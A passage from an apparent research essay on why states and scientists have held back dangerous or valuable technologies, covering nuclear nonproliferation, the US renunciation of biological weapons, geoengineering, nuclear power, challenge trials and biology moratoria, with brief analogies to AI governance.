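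Solingen's theory fits some of the other cases less closely. South Korea's economy already depended on exports when Park began his programme, so that dependence did not stop him from trying, though it did give the Americans something to threaten. Sweden was a trading nation throughout, so trade by itself does not explain why it first pursued the bomb and then gave it up.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans looked instead at the leaders. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argued that very few leaders really want the bomb. Those who do feel both fear and pride, because they see their nation as locked in opposition to an enemy and as that enemy's equal or better. This explanation is limited for Sweden and South Korea, where something other than a change of leader must have changed the policy. Tage Erlander was Swedish prime minister from 1946 to 1969, and Park both launched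 the South Korean programme and cancelled the French purchase. Hymans could reply that Erlander never gave the final order to build, which is what the theory would predict of a leader who didn't feel both fear and pride.

India's ten-year delay in answering China's bomb rested on a few people and a disputed cost estimate. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building a bomb, partly because officials put the cost at $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors. Shastri compromised by allowing secret preparations for an explosion. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed any nuclear explosive and stopped the preparations. After Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a test lobbied Indira Gandhi, who approved the one held in 1974.

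Norms are the hardest of these causes to assess, because the strongest evidence for them is the NPT and states often joined it late. South Korea ratified the treaty in April 1975 while it was still trying to buy the French plant. South Africa joined in 1991, after it had dismantled its bombs. Bunk describes the early treaty as a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier", and several countries with active programmes had stayed outside it. It became more useful in the years after India's test, when the main exporters agreed on lists of equipment they would sell only under international safeguards. By 1975 it had 91 members, up from 46.

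The NPT may also have made it normal to forgo nuclear weapons. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, points out that giving up nuclear weapons by law is a sacrifice for every state, because none can know what threats it will face, yet most have done it. Sagan thinks the NPT also strengthened opponents of the bomb inside each country by creating officials and campaigners with a stake in keeping the promise.

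Alliances offered the most direct way for one state to influence another's decision about whether to build nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro argue that a state gets the bomb only if it faces a serious threat from which no reliable ally protects it and is strong enough to build the bomb before its enemies attack. An ally can therefore keep a state from building the bomb by offering protection or by threatening to withdraw it. After 1974 the United States did both. It repeated its guarantees to allies in Europe and Asia that were willing to forgo nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. Bunk calls these arrangements transactional.

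Economic pressure worked in a similar way. Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that a civilian nuclear programme creates political obstacles to building a bomb, although most people assume it brings one closer. He finds that countries with such programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. Sweden and South Korea, for example, relied on foreign help for their reactors and stood to lose it if they sought weapons. Miller has also argued that sanctions look less effective than they are, because the countries most afraid of them never start a weapons programme and so never appear in the record.

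In *The Right Tool*, Petrovics (2021) finds that lasting commitments to cooperate have done most to persuade states to roll back their programmes, and that coercion carries the greatest risk of making things worse. As South Korea's case illustrates, a threat to abandon an ally may stop its programme in the short term, but it also confirms the fear of abandonment that led the ally to start it.

No single theory explains all these cases. The most plausible explanation is alliances and outside pressure for South Korea and Taiwan, domestic politics for Argentina and Brazil, and a mixture of the two for Sweden. There is no good evidence that fear of the weapon was the decisive cause in any of them.

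### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without pressure from an ally, and the officials who advised on the decision left unusually full records. That April, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow. The government's use of herbicides and tear gas in the Vietnam War was already notorious. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, agreed and ordered the review in May.

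In October the staff of the National Security Council summarised the results. Biological agents were cheap, and a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles, but nobody could confine the effects or predict them confidently. The United States could not use them to retaliate quickly, because it might take a long time to notice that it was under attack, and its own germs would then need more time to make the enemy ill. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would already have done the killing. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility".

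They set out four options, ranging from a full arsenal to research for defence only. Keeping the arsenal would have had "unacceptable" political consequences and no military advantage to offset them. Laird's office recommended defensive research only, and every agency agreed except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The Pentagon's civilian leaders were on Nixon's side, although Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that the Pentagon had wanted to match Soviet capabilities and that Nixon overruled the generals.

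Nixon announced the decision on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) renounced every method of biological warfare, directed Laird to recommend how to dispose of existing stocks, and limited further work to defence. It still allowed the offensive research needed to understand what defenders might face.

Money had little to do with Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. The government was spending $800,000 a year to replace 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus for destroying crops, which is a trivial sum for a superpower. The same officials reviewed chemical weapons at the same time, and the public detested those too, but Nixon kept them for retaliation while promising never to use them first. He kept them because the armed forces had a plausible use for them but not for biological weapons. The staff thought a chemical counter-attack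 might at least force enemy troops into the same masks and heavy clothing that American soldiers would have to wear.

The best-documented reason for the renunciation is therefore that the weapons offered little reward, but risk also played a part. Matthew Meselson, a biologist and former Harvard colleague of Kissinger's, sent Kissinger studies showing that the weapons were of limited use and high risk (Wampler, 2001, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*). Nixon's science advisers had also recommended giving up the weapons and destroying the stocks.

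Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* argues that American planners feared poor and hostile states would copy their germ weapons as a cheap answer to the American nuclear arsenal. Secret field trials had already shown that the weapons could kill on an enormous scale. On this account, when Nixon renounced them, he was sending other countries the misleading message that germ weapons were hardly worth the effort.

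Joy admired the decision for much the same reason, and the two explanations are compatible. A second way to kill whole populations adds little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but a great deal for a country with none. So the United States would have lost by showing others how to make the weapons, even if they worked perfectly. But the staff did not make this argument in their October summary. They noted that almost any industrial country could produce the agents, then called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable". Fear of spread probably contributed to the decision, but there is less evidence for that explanation than for low military value.

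Nixon also stood to gain from the announcement. He made it at Fort Detrick, the centre of the biological programme, to get the most publicity, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor could never have achieved it. Leaders who get credit for giving up a weapon don't need to fear the weapon as much to make that choice.

In 1972 the United States and more than 100 other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the possession of biological weapons except for defensive research. The treaty came after the American decision to give up these weapons and did not cause it. It had no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union signed it while running an illegal weapons programme. Wampler reports that the CIA also violated Nixon's order by secretly keeping 100 grams of anthrax, along with smallpox and other agents. A Senate committee exposed the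 stockpile in 1975.

### Weapons that promised too little

Some abandoned weapons were dangerous, but their builders also had practical reasons to drop them. The United States spent fifteen years and about a billion dollars trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft that could have stayed in the air for days. The reactor needed heavy shielding to protect the crew, and a crash could have scattered radioactive material over a wide area. Verfassungsblog cites both risk and cost as reasons such projects ended. When President John F. Kennedy cancelled the American project in 1961, he told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. By then, long-range missiles could do the same job without a crew. The danger of a crash made the aircraft harder to justify, but Kennedy would have had good reason to cancel it even if the reactor had been perfectly safe.

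Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion, had a similar problem. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all considered them and gave them up. Material radioactive enough to disable soldiers quickly also decays quickly, so an army can't store it for long. Reactors that could make enough of it could make plutonium for bombs instead. All three countries used their reactors that way, so their decision to give up radiological weapons is weak evidence that fear held them back.

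### When the reward was small or the choice was forced

How well the risk-reward explanation fits depends on what counts as a risk. Mattiacci and Jones treat each stage of a nuclear programme, including its abandonment, as a decision in which governments weigh benefits against drawbacks. If any drawback counts as a risk, the explanation covers nearly everything in this history. Park weighed the bomb against the loss of American support, and Kennedy weighed the aircraft against its price. But the explanation then means little more than that governments stop when stopping looks better to them, and it would not explain how they respond to dangerous technologies in particular.

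A narrower version of the claim counts only the harm that the technology itself might do. Sweden and the American renunciation of biological weapons partly fit this version, South Africa may fit, and South Korea and Taiwan do not. Swedish campaigners feared that nuclear weapons would attract an attack, American planners feared that their enemies would copy their biological weapons, and the South African government probably feared that its opponents would inherit its arsenal. But each country also had other reasons to give up the weapons. Sweden had an American promise, the United States had nuclear weapons, and South Africa faced fewer enemies and had a government that was losing power.

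Fear seems to have mattered most where the weapon had become less useful, so that the risk, *p* × *H*, had to exceed only a small reward, *R*. American protection gave Sweden some of what it wanted from a bomb, and the United States already had a better deterrent than biological weapons. These cases support Matthew Barnett and colleagues' point about substitutes more than their conclusion that humanity failed to control nuclear weapons, because having a substitute allowed so many countries to do without the bomb.

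Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up nuclear weapons too, but these were Soviet weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union collapsed, and the three countries received economic and security assistance in exchange. South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. The other nine states that built them still have them. They include the United States and Russia, the Soviet Union's successor. These two had the most to fear from each other's weapons, and nobody else could protect or coerce them.

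## Why have valuable civilian technologies been held back?

States mostly gave up weapons that had become less useful to them. Some civilian technologies are a harder test of the risk-reward explanation, because people held them back even though the benefits looked enormous. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. For each, he estimated what society had lost and identified who might have profited and who held it back.

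### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the planet to counteract climate change. Heninger looked at the most discussed form, in which aircraft would spread reflective particles through the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in a similar way. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide, which cooled the planet by about 0.5 degrees Celsius over the next two years, according to *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic study.

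Heninger estimated that a programme would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and, by mid-century, benefit the world by $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Side effects, such as less output from solar panels, might reduce that benefit by $100 billion. A large country seemed most likely to try it, because it could pay for the programme itself and would not need a global agreement first. The biggest oil companies made $10 billion to $25 billion a year in profit and might have wanted to protect their market, but they risked a backlash that would shut them out of parts of it. A coastal city could build dikes to protect itself for the same cost or less.

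No country has tried geoengineering. At first scientists held it back by not writing about it, because the subject was taboo. Before 2006 they published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 the number had risen above 50. But most climate scientists still opposed the technology, the United Nations climate panel's reports did not recommend outdoor experiments, and government agencies rarely paid for them. When researchers proposed one, environmental groups campaigned against it, often together with indigenous groups. Heninger counted two attempts at outdoor experiments between 2010 and 2023, and neither went ahead.

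The best-known attempt was Harvard University's SCoPEx project, a plan to release small amounts of material such as calcium carbonate from a balloon and measure how the particles behaved. The first flight, planned for June 2021 over northern Sweden, would have released no particles, The Harvard Crimson reported. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous Scandinavian peoples, objected anyway, and the Swedish Space Corporation canceled the flight. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without having run any field tests, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*.

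Many opponents of solar geoengineering judged the risk too high. The particles stay up for only about a year, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the spraying stopped suddenly after several decades, the warming it had hidden would arrive very quickly, an effect known as termination shock. Other opponents had different reasons. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, explains that its writer had always known about termination shock but turned against even research after coming to think that climate change was less catastrophic than people say, which makes an emergency measure less valuable. The Saami Council worried about unforeseen consequences but also objected on principle to technology for manipulating the atmosphere.

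Heninger thought geoengineering was much less risky than letting climate change continue. That is a confident claim about something nobody has tested outdoors, and he considered the lack of tests the most effective argument against using it. Rick Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary of Heninger's studies, pointed out that people oppose experiments partly because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, and that this opposition is why nobody has shown it. The delay therefore prevented some of the research that could have shown whether delaying was justified. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the technology responsibly.

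Opposition to solar geoengineering has weakened since Heninger wrote. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on it in Reykjavik, a few years after hundreds of researchers had called for an end to public funding of such research (Heatmap News, *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). A British government agency is spending £56.8 million on a research programme that includes small outdoor experiments. Stardust, an Israeli-American company developing its own reflective particles, has raised $75 million and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). Two former insiders said that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology in private (Hiar, *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, 2026).

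Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering. In the latest legislative sessions, lawmakers in 29 states introduced 70 bills to restrict it or other weather modification, but only one passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) attributes the bills mainly to misinformation, including the theory that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. If so, these lawmakers were responding mainly to a risk that does not exist.

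Newer estimates also make geoengineering look more expensive. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) puts the cost of a full-scale system at about $100 billion a year, assuming it uses manufactured solid particles instead of sulphur dioxide. That is still a tenth or less of Heninger's estimate of the benefit, but far fewer countries could afford it. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) finds that only ten states could field the aircraft needed to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century, and that only the United States and China could do so against strong opposition. *The Geoengineering Put*, by contrast, predicts that low costs will tempt a single country suffering badly from the heat to deploy it. If Horton and colleagues are right, the US and Chinese governments can largely decide whether the restraint lasts.

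### Nuclear power

Some countries embraced nuclear power and others refused it, and comparing them helps show what restraint depended on. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster in Soviet Ukraine, Italy held a referendum on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won 70% to 80% of the vote on each. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. The government that took office in 2008 called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and began planning new reactors. In 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan, 94% of Italian voters rejected the plan.

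Germany also reversed its policy on nuclear power. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens decided to phase it out slowly, Angela Merkel's government undid that decision, and Merkel then ordered her own phase-out after Fukushima. The last German plants closed in April 2023. Heninger cites a study by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which found that shutting down half of Germany's plants added $1.6 billion in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage each year, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion.

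On those figures, Germany gave up $17 for every dollar it gained, before counting the deaths. The measured risk can't explain that decision, though the risk Germans perceived might. Some opponents also cared about things the study did not value in dollars. The writer Jerry Mander, quoted in a Commonweal essay, raised an objection in 1977 that would apply even to a perfectly safe reactor: anyone who accepts nuclear plants must "also accept a techno-scientific-industrial-military elite" to run them.

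In the United States, opponents defeated individual nuclear plants but never won a national ban. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Of the reactors that American companies had begun since 1978, only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were complete or nearly complete by 2023. Heninger could not tell whether this happened because regulators had no stake in getting plants built or because activists deliberately used the rules to stop construction.

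To estimate the loss, he assumed that nuclear plants replaced coal for 20% of American electricity, or about 800 terawatt-hours a year, and that under different rules nuclear power would cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal. That would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear power 0.03, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. But if the plants replaced natural gas, they would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and save almost no money. Between 2010 and 2022, gas rose from 24% to 40% of American electricity while coal fell from 45% to 20%, so power companies have had less and less reason to want new reactors.

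France took the opposite course and now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Who made the decision explains the difference better than dependence on imported oil does. The French government announced its building programme without any public or parliamentary debate, and the large protests that followed achieved much less than protests elsewhere, while Italy let its voters decide soon after a nuclear accident. France did turn to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis because it had no oil of its own, but Italy imported most of its oil too.

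Accidents mattered, but in several countries opposition to nuclear power began before them. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, and American construction costs began to climb around 1970, nine years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. In Germany, no company started building a new plant after 1982, four years before Chernobyl. Merkel's decision to close Germany's plants after Fukushima is the best evidence that an accident can change the outcome, because her government had recently chosen to keep them open. Fukushima seems to have given a well-organised movement the support it had lacked, even though the Japanese government has confirmed only one death from the radiation.

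Some countries have reconsidered giving up nuclear power. Belgium was phasing it out when Heninger wrote, but its parliament repealed the phase-out law in May 2025. The same year, Italy's government approved a bill that would allow reactors to return. In the United States, the pressure for more nuclear power comes largely from AI companies, which hope to add five to fifty gigawatts by 2028, according to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025). Constellation Energy plans to reopen the Three Mile Island plant and sell all of the plant's electricity to Microsoft, C3 News Mag reports.

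These deals change who benefits from a reactor. The public benefits greatly from cleaner air, but a power company earns nothing from it. Technology companies that urgently need electricity will pay for it, and restraint weakened once a few of them wanted it badly enough. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* objects that the government is using a supposed AI race with China to discard Cold War-era safety limits.

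### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary late-stage vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. Researchers ran at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, for diseases such as malaria, cholera and influenza. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a group called 1DaySooner found 38,000 people who wanted to take part in one. Yet the first Covid challenge trial came only after regulators had approved several vaccines using ordinary trials.

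Heninger estimated that challenge trials could have delivered COVID-19 vaccines two months earlier. Over 25 months, the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion and killed 1.1 million to 1.4 million people there, an average of roughly $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and 100,000 deaths every two months. He also compared American deaths in the first year of the pandemic with deaths in the second, when vaccines were available. By that method, having vaccines two months earlier would have saved only about 20,000 people.

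The two-month saving is doubtful. Before a challenge trial can start, researchers have to produce the virus to medical standards, find a dose that causes only mild illness, and set up isolation units. Heninger writes that this preparation usually takes 12 to 18 months and could take as few as eight, but his estimate assumes that researchers could have finished it by July 2020. If they had started in January and taken eight months, a two-month trial would have ended in November, the month Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. An emergency effort might have been faster. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a study that estimated the saving at one to eight months.

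Covid was also unusually easy to study without deliberately infecting people, because so many were already catching it. A critic made this argument in Genetic Literacy Project's *Human challenge trials* (June 2020), at a time when the world was recording close to 100,000 new cases a day on average. On this view, deliberate infection would have endangered volunteers for very little gain.

In the United States, a challenge trial needs the approval of an ethics committee called an institutional review board. Congress created this system in 1974 after a series of scandals. At the Willowbrook School, for example, researchers had run hepatitis challenge trials on mentally disabled children. In the Tuskegee study, officials had left Black men with syphilis untreated to observe the disease. Opponents of challenge trials still cite Tuskegee, although it was not a vaccine trial.

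Like other regulators, the boards get more blame for harm than credit for benefit, because the scientists and their institution get the prestige of a discovery. A board doesn't have to justify a refusal, and researchers can't appeal it. Drug regulators have similar protection from outside pressure. The Food and Drug Administration, with Pfizer's support, resisted political demands to approve a vaccine before the 2020 presidential election.

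But Heninger does not name a board that rejected a Covid challenge trial. He infers the boards' influence from their incentives and from the delay, which is weaker evidence than a record of refusals. Boards had also approved dozens of challenge trials for other diseases. Their caution probably slowed the Covid trials, but the long preparation might have delayed them nearly as much.

### Why the restraint lasted

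Korzekwa thinks social norms hold back a technology most effectively when enforceable rules support them. He expects that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of regulators, it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. A chief executive who proposed building a reactor without following the safety rules would also risk their reputation. In both fields, the rules make it clear when someone has acted unacceptably.

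Geoengineering had few rules, and the norm against it mainly restrained scientists who cared what their peers thought. In 2022 a small American company called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in Mexico, and the Mexican government responded by announcing a ban. The company's founder, Luke Iseman, told Noema that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it." When Harvard gave up its SCoPEx experiment, the climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that responsible researchers who hold back leave room for irresponsible ones (Temple, 2024, *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*).

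Korzekwa doubts that a taboo could work for AI as it did for geoengineering, because AI is an established field in which many people have already built careers. Enforceable rules would also be harder to write for AI than for nuclear power. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant soon after construction begins, but they may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine.

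Restraint can also make a technology less attractive later. The cost of a new technology typically falls by a constant percentage each time the total amount built doubles. If that percentage were 20%, a plant that cost 100 at first would cost 64 after two doublings and about 33 after five. A country that stopped after two doublings because of the risk would not get the cheaper plants. The high price would become another reason not to build, and could hold the technology back long after people had stopped worrying about the risk.

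Nuclear costs in France and the United States followed this pattern until about 1970 and then began to rise. Korzekwa argues that American regulations and public opposition prevented builders from learning to build plants cheaply and safely. That probably explains only part of the increase, because France kept building reactors and its costs rose too, although much more gradually. He is also unsure whether limits on deployment would slow dangerous AI in the same way, since developers may be able to make more powerful systems without releasing many of them.

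### Who could have collected the benefit?

Korzekwa's strongest doubt about all three cases is that any one actor may have had little incentive to pursue the technology, even if society lost a lot by forgoing it. The gap between society's loss and any one actor's potential gain is large even on Heninger's own estimates.

| Technology | Estimated benefit to society | What one actor might have gained |
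|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| American nuclear power in place of coal | $16 billion and 20,000 lives a year, plus less climate damage | Part of the $16 billion, shared among power companies and their customers |
| Covid challenge trials | $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion in the United States | Perhaps billions of dollars in profit for a vaccine maker |

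For geoengineering and the vaccine trials, the best-placed actor would have received roughly 1% of the benefit or less. Even that estimate may be too high for the vaccine makers. Heninger thought that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more by selling two months earlier, but Korzekwa pointed out that demand for vaccines was not changing quickly, so they might mostly have made the same sales sooner. If he is right, the companies had little reason to fight the ethics boards.

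The figure for geoengineering may be too low. Heninger based it on what large countries already spend on climate policy and expect to gain from it. But the United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and a quarter of even $1 trillion a year would be $250 billion. Korzekwa accepted that the temptation could have been closer to either $10 billion or $1 trillion. Most of the benefit is also decades away, so he was not surprised that no country had deployed the technology yet, but he found the lack of research harder to explain.

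The cases are still some evidence despite this doubt. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials and would like cheaper ones. Governments are supposed to care about public health even when nobody profits from it, which is why they subsidise solar panels and obesity research. Germany's government accepted that its voters would pay more for electricity and that more of them would die from air pollution.

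AI differs most from the technologies that were held back in how much of its value a company can capture. A company can charge for each use of an AI model, but it couldn't charge everyone who benefited if it cooled the climate through geoengineering. Korzekwa expected the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and he noted that Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. A company that keeps more of the benefit will accept more danger before it stops, and it can afford to fight regulators who try to stop it.

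## Why have scientists stopped their own research?

Scientists who halt their own research rarely have a product to sell, but they give up discoveries and the careers that come with them. A taboo kept most climate scientists from starting research on geoengineering. Biologists have gone further and publicly asked one another to stop work they knew how to do or hoped to do. They did this over recombinant DNA in 1974, human cloning in 1997, heritable gene editing in 2015 and mirror life in 2024.

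### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was working on ways to join DNA from different organisms, including SV40, a virus that carries tumour genes. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is widely used in laboratories and also lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked and copied itself.

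Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter asking scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment (*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Cohen and Boyer were among the eleven who signed. The signers admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that scientists who complied would have to postpone or possibly abandon some worthwhile experiments.

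This is close to what Collier calls a smoking gun. The scientists wrote down their reason for stopping in advance, and it was the danger of the technology itself. But they concluded only that they did not know whether the risk exceeded the reward, and that a delay would let them find out.

Many scientists protested against the moratorium, which Time's *Doomsday* called a stopgap, but everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that containment should match the estimated risk of each experiment. Containment included physical barriers, such as filters and airlocks, and biological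 ones, such as bacteria too weak to live outside a laboratory. Scientists were still to defer a few experiments, including work with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs. The standards would be strictest at first and change with the evidence.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in July 1976. It graded laboratories from P1, which required ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving. A separate scale graded the bacteria by how well they could survive outside the laboratory. At its middle level, only one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive. Scientists complied partly from a sense of professional duty and partly because the NIH paid for the vast majority of the projects and could withdraw the money. Within a few years, experience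 with the organisms showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH relaxed the rules. By 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by bacteria that carried a human gene.

The general halt lasted about seven months, and the caution that followed lasted a few years. Quasi-option value would predict this outcome because the scientists were uncertain about the danger, could not retrieve an organism once it escaped, and could learn more through separate research on weakened bacteria.

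Critics say Asilomar did more to protect scientists from outside regulation than to protect the public from their experiments. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, subjects on which molecular biologists had no special authority. Legislators proposed controls on the research over the next few years, but Congress passed none. The National Library of Medicine says the scientists' own efforts did much to calm the public.

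Avoiding regulation was probably not the original motive, because Berg held back his own experiment before he had published the technique, when no legislator was threatening to regulate it. Asilomar also did not prevent all outside regulation. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months and then passed its own ordinance.

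The objection is a stronger criticism of the rules than of the halt. The NIH was both the field's main funder and its overseer, and its guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. This system has a good reputation largely because the organisms proved harmless, so nobody learned whether it would have contained a dangerous one.

### Human cloning

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep that its scientists had cloned from an adult cell. Within days President Bill Clinton barred the use of federal money to clone a human being and asked privately funded researchers to hold off too. A large federation of American biological societies adopted a voluntary five-year moratorium. Many countries then passed laws against human cloning. Nineteen European states signed a protocol against it in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in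 2001. The US Congress never passed a ban because its members could not agree whether to also prohibit cloning embryos for research.

Cloning a person was clearly dangerous. The Roslin team had got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs, and comparable attempts in people would have meant many miscarriages and probably some badly ill babies. The odds in primates were still poor two decades later. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two live births.

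Human cloning also offered little reward. Ordinary fertility treatment, with donated eggs or sperm where necessary, already gives most infertile couples a child, and a clone of a dead relative would be a new person with the same genes. The small reward helps explain why the halt has held in the United States without a federal ban. A company with ties to a religious sect said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby, but it never offered evidence.

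Human cloning is easy to explain by risk and reward because the risk was high and the reward small. Matthew Barnett and colleagues are right that it proves little about technologies that bring large advantages quickly. Risk and reward may not fully explain even this case, since many people objected to cloning a human being on principle and would have done so even if the procedure had been perfectly safe.

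### Heritable gene editing

Doctors already treat some patients by editing genes in their blood or liver cells, and the patients' children don't inherit those changes. An edit to an embryo spreads to every cell, including future eggs or sperm, so descendants inherit it. In March 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made such edits look feasible, a group including Berg and his co-organiser David Baltimore published an appeal that strongly discouraged any attempt to make a gene-edited baby. That October, UNESCO's bioethics committee opposed changes that descendants would inherit, in part because they could "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015). In December, an international summit said no one should go ahead until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society had reached a broad consensus. Congress also began attaching a provision to its spending laws that bars the Food and Drug Administration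 from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had broken the norm by editing human embryos to try to make the children immune to HIV. Three children were eventually born. The Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* (2025) describes an immediate backlash from scientists, who said the technology was too new for human reproduction. The Chinese government charged He with illegal medical practices, and he served a three-year prison sentence. Several American scientists had known about the plan but had not made it public. The norm was strong enough to ruin He's career, but it did not prevent the experiment, and his punishment came too late to protect the children.

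The safety problem remains because CRISPR often edits some of an embryo's cells and not others, and doctors can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. Those cells may be edited correctly while others contain errors. A 2020 report by the American and British science academies found it "difficult to envision" a reliable check, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

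Medical demand is also very small. Most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can screen several embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing would help only those whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders put such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. The academies estimated that India might have 200 couples certain to pass on one blood disorder, and that sub-Saharan Africa might have thousands who would pass on sickle cell disease.

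Some entrepreneurs see a larger market. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, Max Berry, a biologist and co-founder of the company Nucleostream, argued that editing embryos to prevent disease has almost no benefit and that the real use is enhancement, such as making children taller or more intelligent. Scientists doubt that editing would work well for a trait as complex as intelligence. But if parents believed it would, the potential reward would be much greater than that from a dozen births a year.

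Restraint over gene-edited babies has weakened as companies have become interested. In August 2025 a start-up originally called Manhattan Project became the first company to announce that it planned to work towards them (NPR, 2025). It closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started another company, Origin Genomics. In June 2026 scientists edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, which raised fears about where this could lead (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). Origin wants to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). The company therefore accepts that the decision should depend on risk and reward, but disputes the estimates of them.

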